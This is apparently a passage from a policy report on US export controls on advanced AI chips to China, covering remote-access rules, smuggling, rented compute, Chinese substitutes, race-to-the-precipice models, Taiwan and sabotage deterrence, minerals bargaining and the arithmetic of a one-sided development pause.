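The Chinese company could still evade the limit by renting 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres, staying below the threshold at every one. It could not easily train one large model on such scattered chips, but it could use them to answer customers' questions with models it had already trained. The rule also exempts computing power for recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

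Parties to existing arrangements have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review their applications case by case but will still presume refusal for most direct sales to China. The government can therefore tighten or loosen the rule without changing its text.

A second part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer there unless its headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. This brings the number of countries for which advanced chips need a licence to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). In the arms trade, the neighbours of an embargoed state pose the same problem, but the Security Council has rarely restricted them. BIS has acted on suspicion alone and has said it may add more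 countries.

The third part requires contract manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung to now get a licence to supply an advanced AI chip, unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Designers from China could previously rely on statements about the chip's characteristics, but the rule limits this. Both manufacturers stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule also affects companies that nobody suspects of helping China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers from Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so their production will stop unless BIS has already approved them.

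It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. Its authority covers exports of goods, software and technology, and it had previously advised that renting out computing power was none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill but the Senate did not. A court might more readily accept the conditions that BIS attaches to new chips than its claim of authority over chips that data centres bought legally years ago.

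BIS also asserts that some past rentals were already illegal. In its view, an older control applies whenever a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has invited violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. If BIS is right, some of the leakage that the industry regarded as lawful business was illegal.

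### Approvals, deliveries and use

The account of stocks, production and leakage that applies to weapons also works for chips, with one extra item for computing power rented abroad:

*compute available to Chinese developers = chips in service − failures and retirements + domestic production + licensed deliveries + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad*

Outsiders know most about the licensed deliveries, but the published figures measure different stages of a sale.

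| Stage | Reported figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to export | 3.4 million chips | Released November 2026 |
| BIS approved | About 879,000 chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Chips waited in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Early November 2026 |
| Nvidia recorded as licensed sales | $2.4 billion | Quarter ended 25 October 2026 |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence data on 19 November. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and received permission for 75,000, while Tencent received permission for all 150,000 it requested. Baidu and the carmaker BYD also received permission for all the chips they requested. The four companies account for 272,000 chips, less than a third of the total. The Pentagon lists all four among companies it accuses of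 aiding China's military, though it had formally listed only Tencent when BIS approved the licences.

US approval permits a sale, but China can still block the import. By early November, around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips there were legally already in the embargoed territory, but the companies that wanted them could not use them.

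The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion. The sales would cover at most 80,000 H200s, since they include other licensed chips of the same generation. In the previous quarter, the first in which China allowed imports, these sales were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or about $1 billion at most. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the waiting chips as sold, or the number in Hong Kong is too high. The revenue and the reports on individual buyers both suggest that deliveries to users were closer to 100,000 than to the 879,000 approved.

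On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping even licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not say why or for how long.

Finding out which chips Chinese developers use is even harder. Researchers recently looked for numerical patterns that different kinds of chip leave in a model's published weights, the numbers that training produces. They concluded that leading Chinese models had probably been trained on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the licensed deliveries cannot explain this finding. The finding does not prove smuggling either, because until November 2026 a Chinese company could often rent the same chips in another country.

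China's own production is the largest uncertainty. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The approvals of the following winter and spring covered more than four times as many chips, and the H200 is better than Huawei's chips were at the time. But Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective, and Chinese companies have since been expanding production.

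### Smuggling

Like the brokers who armed Liberia, chip smugglers rely on front companies and false papers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist.

The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026. According to Reuters, prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. That sum is slightly larger than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best quarter of 2026. If all of it had been spent on eight-chip servers at an assumed $300,000 each, it would have bought about 67,000 chips. That is an upper estimate, and no court has yet tested the allegation.

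Enforcement can be slow, as the Megaspeed case shows. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected its sites, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid damaging relations with China.

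The investigation was also difficult because much of Megaspeed's business was lawful. Companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. Only moving the chips to China was clearly illegal. Inspectors can confirm that the servers are in place on the day they visit, but not that they will stay there.

One of Nvidia's Blackwell systems contains 72 chips and weighs nearly two tons, so a cargo flight like those that supplied Liberia, with about 33 tons on board, could carry some 1,300 chips. Huang used to argue that the systems' weight made large-scale smuggling implausible, because nobody could hide one in a backpack. AI chips have few makers, which is also true of heavy weapons and helps investigators trace them, but the chips are valuable enough per kilogram to be worth flying anywhere.

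Estimates of the total smuggled are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the central figure is right, that is more than China seems to have received under the 2026 licences.

### Renting chips abroad

By 2026, renting chips abroad probably gave Chinese developers more access to computing power than smuggling did, and it carried much less risk. A developer would sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, for example, send its data over the internet and receive the trained model back.

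The amount of business the November rule put in doubt gives some sense of the scale. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The business at risk abroad was therefore about five or six times the $9.6 billion that four quarters of licensed sales at $2.4 billion each would bring in. The forecast is only an indirect measure, because the new licences for five countries also affect customers with no link to China. Kress expected no loss of revenue, since other buyers were waiting for the same chips.

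The restrictions affected Chinese companies immediately. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia and suspended talks on other deals. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions would set back companies across China.

An embargo's sponsor can cut off rented chips more easily than smuggled goods. A smuggled rifle works for decades and a smuggled chip for several years, but a rented chip stays in someone else's building, and the developer loses access to it the day the operator ends the contract. A country that rents its chips is therefore more exposed to a sudden tightening of the embargo than one that has smuggled the same number. However, tighter rules would not affect models that a developer has already trained on rented chips.

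### Beijing's own limits on imports

China has refused some of the chips it could legally have bought. Soon after the United States promised in July 2025 to license the H20 again, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. They treated the H200 similarly. It could be imported only from mid-2026 and in small numbers, and Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them.

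The Chinese government seems to want to avoid the mistake of Turkey and Pakistan, which neglected their own factories while American weapons were plentiful. If China's internet companies can fill their data centres with H200s, they have little reason to buy from Huawei, and Chinese chipmakers lose the orders that would help them improve. Security may also be a real concern, since members of Congress want American chips to transmit their location.

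Beijing's import limits clearly hurt Chinese AI developers, who asked for millions of chips. Beijing let some companies import about 10,000 each, which leaves it room to change course. The limits also make the American embargo look more effective than it is. A Chinese company may lack H200s because Washington refused, because Beijing refused or because Nvidia chose not to supply them, and the number of chips in China will be the same in each case.

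### What Congress may add

In early December 2026 three bills on chips were close to becoming law. On 3 December the last committee chair whose consent they needed agreed to include them in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final text, and the administration could still lobby for changes. Congress dropped a similar measure from the bill in 2025 after Nvidia campaigned against it.

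The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Its provisions on remote access could settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority. The Match Act would push allies to adopt the American limits on chipmaking equipment and, if they had not done so after a period of negotiation, would direct the administration to impose the limits on foreign companies. An earlier version would have stopped ASML from servicing machines it had already sold to China, which would have hurt Chinese chip factories much as losing spare parts hurts an air force. Under the current version, ASML would need American permission to service them.

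The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by directing the Commerce Department to require a way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted, such as software that reports their location or inspections of the data centre. Nvidia had long resisted such a legal requirement, but on 30 November it announced that it would make some foreign customers use its own tracking software.

The act's effect would depend on which method the department chooses. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the version a House committee passed in March mentions "periodic" inspections. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can put the servers back in time, so only surprise visits would help much. That version also gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement, and until then exporters could keep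 shipping chips without any such check.

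## Whether the chip embargo slows the AI race or helps an agreement

American officials want the chip embargo to keep Chinese AI models behind American ones. If it does, American developers may be able to proceed more cautiously, and China may make concessions to get better chips. But the embargo could also push China to build its own chips, or give it a reason to act before it falls further behind.

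### How far Chinese models trail

The lag is the time since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does today. Measuring it requires a common scale for models released at different times. The research institute Epoch AI provides one, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores, so it can compare two models even if they have no tests in common.

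On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI put the gap between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, but only on cyber tasks. These figures agree fairly well, though models that developers use only internally could be further apart.

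The gap between scores on a single day is a much less stable measure. In early October, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only 3 percent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the top American model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 81.1. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

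Part of the difference comes from the tests, since models can score alike on easy questions and far apart on hard ones. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, which slightly lowered the Chinese scores. Rankings can also change quickly. An earlier Kimi model fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, after several American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An average over several years is therefore better evidence of the lag than the latest ranking.

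### Why a large compute gap leaves a small lag

In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the processing power and China 15 percent. The survey covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and it counted chips that Chinese companies rented abroad towards the country that housed them. Even so, the gap in compute is much larger than a lag of seven months might suggest.

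One reason is that compute and methods both improve very quickly. Suppose that each side's compute grows fourfold a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Both rates are close to estimates that Epoch AI has published. Together they multiply what a developer can do by 12 every year, so the time a developer needs to reach the leader's present position is:

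*lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(12)*

A compute ratio of 5:1 gives a lag of about eight months, close to the measured lag. If a stricter embargo doubled the ratio to 10:1, the lag would rise to only 11 months. Halving the restricted side's supplies would be a great success for an arms embargo, but here it would add about three months to the lag.

The embargo would matter more if progress slowed. If neither side could add compute and only methods improved, a 5:1 compute ratio would amount to a lead of about 18 months. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers improve their methods as fast as American ones. They have done so partly through their own ingenuity. DeepSeek's V3, for example, had 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but used only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek's engineers also rewrote low-level code to work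 around the slow connections between their H800 chips.

Chinese developers can also learn from their rivals. American researchers publish some of their methods, and a follower avoids the work of finding out which ideas fail. Distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, is more controversial. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models in this way, as The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. If they do rely on it, they can follow closely at low cost but will find it harder to overtake the models they copy.

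Finally, the compute ratio leaves out much of the leakage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Rented chips probably added to the leakage.

The November 2026 restrictions on renting chips abroad partly test how much that access mattered. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months. But in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and American developers increasingly hide their models' intermediate reasoning, the most useful material to copy. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rules contributed.

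### Chinese substitutes for American chips

Huawei is China's most important supplier of AI chips. The 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, combines two processors in one package and has roughly three-quarters of the H200's processing power. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC has to use older machines than TSMC, which lowers its yield, the share of chips that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the 910C's yield had risen to nearly 40 percent from about 20 percent a year earlier.

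Memory is a second bottleneck. Chinese makers were only beginning to produce the high-bandwidth memory that the United States had restricted. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that memory would limit Huawei's output more than processors would. That month Huawei announced that its 2026 chips would use memory it had developed itself.

Some of Huawei's early chip supply came from evading the embargo rather than from Chinese factories. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Huawei processors for front companies, enough for about a million 910C chips. Counting those chips as Chinese production overstates what Chinese factories could make at the time.

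Huawei does not publish production figures, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 chips in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the American government's estimate of no more than 200,000 unless the stockpile from TSMC made up much of the difference. Other Chinese designers were growing too. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times what it had been a year earlier, though it started from very little.

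A substitute chip also needs software. Most AI programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, and moving to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, means rewriting and retesting code. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. But Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now adopting Huawei's chips and moving its code to CANN.

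This industry began before the embargo. China set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, and Huawei launched its first AI chip for data centres in 2019, three years before the embargo on AI chips. But the United States had begun to restrict Huawei that same year, so fear of being cut off may explain some of the early effort, as it may have in Turkey. The embargo helped the industry most clearly by bringing it customers. Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and many bought domestic ones only when the American or Chinese government made it hard to buy Nvidia's.

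American restrictions also hold back China's chip industry, because they cover some of the machines and memory it needs. An embargo on chips alone would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and leave them free to buy the best equipment. The actual rules are closer to this than US officials probably intended, because controls on equipment are looser than controls on chips.

### Preserving a lead or building a competitor

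Some of the best evidence that the embargo hurts Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's also suggests that the embargo hurts. In late 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much AI processing power as Nvidia that year, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output would grow over that period, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

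Opponents of the embargo say it gives up a market and helps a competitor develop. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in 2025, saying that his company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Huang had a commercial interest, but Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, also credits China's progress partly to researchers who can adapt models to domestic hardware. President Trump made the same argument after his trip to China in November 2026, saying that if America does not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

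The two cases are compatible because they concern different periods. China is short of compute now and may have a strong chip industry in ten or fifteen years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claims that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI within five years should therefore give more weight to the present shortage than to China's future chip industry, and someone who expects a rivalry lasting decades should do the reverse.

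The effect of selling chips is also uncertain. Renewed American sales would slow Chinese chipmakers only if the Chinese government let companies buy them freely, and its limits on H200 imports suggest that it would not.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer with a comfortable lead can spend part of it on testing its models or delaying a release. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the logic in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

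*score = capability − safety*

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose A has a capability of 0.9, B has 0.5, and e is 0.8. If A chooses full safety, its score is −0.1, and B can win with any safety level below 0.6. B, the laggard, therefore gains by cutting its safety to just under 0.6, because that gives it a payoff of almost 0.6, while a safe victory for A would give it only 0.2.

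A can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.5. To win, B would then have to cut its safety below 0.1. Letting A win is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to B, so B no longer gains by undercutting A. In general, A's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

An embargo on B widens the lead, but it may also make B more hostile:

| | A's lead | Enmity (e) | A's safety level | Risk of disaster |
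|---|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Effective embargo | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Effective embargo that B resents | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Leaky embargo that B resents | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 55% |

In the last row, the embargo makes the race more dangerous than it would be without one. B's enmity matters more than A's here because it determines how much risk B will take to avoid losing.

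The model also shows why restricting the laggard may achieve nothing. Suppose a third team, C, from the same country as A, has a capability of 0.85 and an enmity towards A of only 0.4. A's lead over C is 0.05, so A's safety level can be at most 0.125, whatever happens to B. This resembles the actual situation, in which practically every leading Western developer ranks between Anthropic and the best Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware. A wider lead over China gives the leading American company more time only if its American competitors slow down too.

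### Later models and the question of how much lead is enough

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they know their own and each other's capabilities. By that reasoning, it could be mildly reassuring that leakage makes China's compute so hard to estimate.

Nicholas Emery-Xu and two colleagues found a more mixed effect in a later model. Publishing the lag would make the race safer if the lag is large, because the rivals can relax, and more dangerous if it is small, because they compete harder. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage almost guarantees victory. The earlier model may exaggerate the pressure on the leader because it assumes the extreme case, in which the higher score always wins.

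*To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) found that when a developer can become dominant quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, and this harms society. When the race takes longer, more risk-taking can benefit society under some conditions. The argument for using a lead to proceed more cautiously is therefore strongest if very powerful AI is close.

None of these models can show whether the leader would choose caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological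 than technical, because Americans treat many doubtful signs of Chinese strength as evidence that the lead is about to disappear.

American officials' behaviour in 2026 gives her argument some support. Bessent has said that American developers need to maintain their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so on this view being ahead is a reason to keep going. The sign of the American reaction to China falling behind matters as much here as in Richardson's arms race equations. The United States should slow down if it is racing out of fear, but may speed up if it is racing for dominance.

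*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It recommends that the United States improve safety, both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that could end with neither country in control of the technology. If the paper is right about China, a stricter embargo would have less benefit, because it would slow a country that is not racing very hard, and would do more harm if it persuaded China to race for superintelligence.

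### Taiwan and expected losses of trade

An embargo can also create an expected shift in power, which can lead to preventive war. In discussions of AI, people most often apply this argument to Taiwan because TSMC has factories there. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

Because of the embargo, China would lose much less from a war that stopped TSMC's factories than it would if it could buy their best chips freely. Closing the factories would also badly hurt American AI developers, so a blockade or attack could narrow the gap in AI between the two countries even if China gained no chips from it.

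In 1941 Japan planned to seize the oil it lacked, but China could not easily do the same with chips. Engineers can repair a captured oilfield and restart production, whereas TSMC's factories need a constant supply of foreign parts, chemicals and software, as well as engineers who might leave or refuse to work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the most advanced machines remotely. China still imports huge numbers of ordinary chips too, and according to Stewart, Epoch AI's research shows that it is more exposed to disruptions in chip supply than the United States is. This exposure gives China a reason for restraint, but that reason will weaken as Chinese factories improve.

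In Copeland's theory of trade expectations, dependence on trade encourages peace when a country expects the trade to continue, and war when it expects a cut-off. Suppose continued trade is worth 10 to China and a cut-off is worth −8. If China thinks there is a 90 percent chance that trade will continue, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2. If its estimate falls to 40 percent, the expected value is −0.8, even though no trade has yet been cut off. By this reasoning, chip rules that change frequently may do more harm than strict but predictable ones.

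The theory is difficult to apply because outsiders cannot observe what Chinese leaders expect. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that they already have little trust in American supplies. If so, further restrictions will not lower their expectations by much. China's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the embargo, and its leaders have many other reasons to want the island and to fear a war. The claim that the embargo has made an attack more likely is an inference from incentives, without direct evidence of Chinese decisions.

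### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that expects its rival to build superintelligence first has options other than war over Taiwan. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let another gain that advantage without trying to stop it. Its rivals could spy on the project, damage its software, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

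"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If each side knows that the other can ruin a bid for dominance, neither should attempt one. The paper recommends that governments make this deterrent more stable by spelling out which steps they would take and by building data centres away from cities. It also recommends that they track advanced chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

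A chip embargo affects this kind of deterrence because it leaves the restricted side fewer ways to catch up, and delaying the leader is an alternative. With a lag of seven months, an attack that delayed the leading project by the same amount would close the gap. The embargo also concentrates compute in American data centres, which are large and easy to find. It could therefore give China both more motive for sabotage and more targets.

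Critics at the RAND Corporation and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, have questioned whether the deterrent would work. A government can see a missile launch, but it may not know when a rival's software project has become dangerous. A developer can copy a model to another site before an attack, and the attacker may not know how much it has destroyed. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Defenders can reply that nuclear deterrence has also survived vague red lines and uncertain damage, although the nuclear powers could at least count each other's missiles.

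Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger. They also note that even unjustified fears of a sudden advantage could make states quick to act in a crisis. Fearon doubts that superintelligence could overcome every measure a country might take to protect its nuclear weapons.

How dangerous the embargo is depends largely on which side of this disagreement is right. A seven-month lag shifts power only slightly if the restricted side gets the same technology seven months later and keeps its nuclear deterrent, but enormously if the first superintelligence lets its owner stop everyone else from building one. In the second case, the country that is behind might have good reason to act early, and it would have to act sooner if the embargo widened the gap.

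### Chips and minerals as bargaining counters

Unlike most parties under an arms embargo, China controls materials that the embargo's sponsor badly needs. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium (a metal used in chips and military radar), about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

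In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened the chip rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States. In April 2025, it responded to Trump's tariffs by adding controls on seven rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and it widened those controls in October. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea that month, China suspended the measures for a year, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It kept its general licensing system and still bans exports to the American military.

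Chips were already part of the bargaining by then. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July 2025 that the renewed sale of H20 chips was part of an arrangement over rare-earth magnets. The United States had therefore used chips to get minerals from China rather than an agreement on AI. China also put pressure on the United States, and its controls on minerals helped persuade Washington to back down in the trade war of 2025.

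The dispute returned in November 2026, when BIS restricted renting chips abroad three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States went ahead alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The ministry also said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders.

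| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases its rule on remote access |
| 17 November | China warns of countermeasures |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 24 November | China extends its pause on the minerals ban by two months |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires |
| 27 January | The pause on the minerals ban expires |
| Mid-February | Existing data centres above the limit need a licence |

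China thus passed up an easy chance to retaliate by letting the pause lapse. Its reasons are less clear. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing regards Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls and has reason to protect that relationship. The dates suggest that China may also be waiting to see how BIS treats licence applications for existing data centres. The minerals pause ends a few weeks before those data centres need their licences, so China can still threaten to retaliate before the deadline.

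### The talks on AI

The two governments held their first talks on AI in September 2026, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gives 27 November as the date of the next round. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue would also cover how to test models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

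After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions this understanding. In its account, China promised greater cooperation on AI in general terms.

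The tighter chip rules did not stop these talks, which counts against the fear that any new restriction would end cooperation, though the rules may still have limited it. A week before the summit, the state newspaper China Daily accused the United States of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports (*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, 2026). China could later use the same complaint to refuse inspections or limits on its developers.

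There is much less evidence that the embargo brought China to the talks. Both governments have their own reasons to fear accidents and attacks involving AI, and they give up little by having an alert channel. Bessent himself said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. Crediting the embargo would require some sign that China made a concession on AI in return for chips, or in the hope of getting them. So far, the visible exchanges have involved minerals and tariffs.

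An agreement to limit the development of AI would require far more of both sides. China would have to accept limits while it was behind, and would probably want chips or a fixed ratio of compute in return, as the Bosnian parties got fixed ratios of weapons. The United States could offer chips only if it was willing to give up some of the lead that the embargo is meant to protect. Older chips are a weak offer, because Beijing already refuses many of the H200s it could buy. Blackwell chips would be a stronger one, but Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only older chips, and Congress may soon ban Blackwell sales to China.

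## Restrictions that bind some AI developers and not others

An agreement between the United States and China would limit developers in both countries. Most existing restrictions on AI developers apply only to some of them:

| Restriction | Who imposes it | Who stays free |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own pause | The company | All its competitors |
| A licence requirement or ban aimed at one company | A government | That company's competitors |
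| A law with a size or compute threshold | A legislature | Developers below the threshold |
| A national rule for all developers | A government | Developers in other countries |

A company's own pause is the restriction least like an embargo, because the company can resume work whenever it likes. A party under an embargo has to find another source or wait for the sponsor to lift it. A pause also tends to bind the leader, since the developer with the most capable models has the most reason to worry about them. It therefore narrows the leader's lead, whereas the chip embargo restricts the party that is already behind.

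### The arithmetic of a one-sided pause

Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B, so B needs four months to reach A's present position. If A stops work and B continues at its old pace:

*remaining lead = lead at the start − length of the pause*

A three-month pause leaves A one month ahead. A six-month pause gives the lead away and puts B two months ahead.

A can make its lead last longer by slowing down instead of stopping. At half speed, it loses half a month of lead every month, so the lead lasts eight months. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 16 months, but A gains much less time for safety work.

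Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. No developer with a four-month lead can provide that much time by pausing alone.

### When the follower depends on the leader

The calculation assumes that B would progress just as fast without A, but Chinese developers seem to depend partly on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that their lag of six to seven months would grow to 13 or 14 if they could not follow American developers so closely. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another.

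How much this protects A depends on when B begins to slow down:

| B's pace while A pauses | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | A leads by 1 month | B leads by 2 months |
| Old pace until level with A, then half | A leads by 1 month | B leads by 1 month |
| Half the old pace throughout | A leads by 2.5 months | A leads by 1 month |

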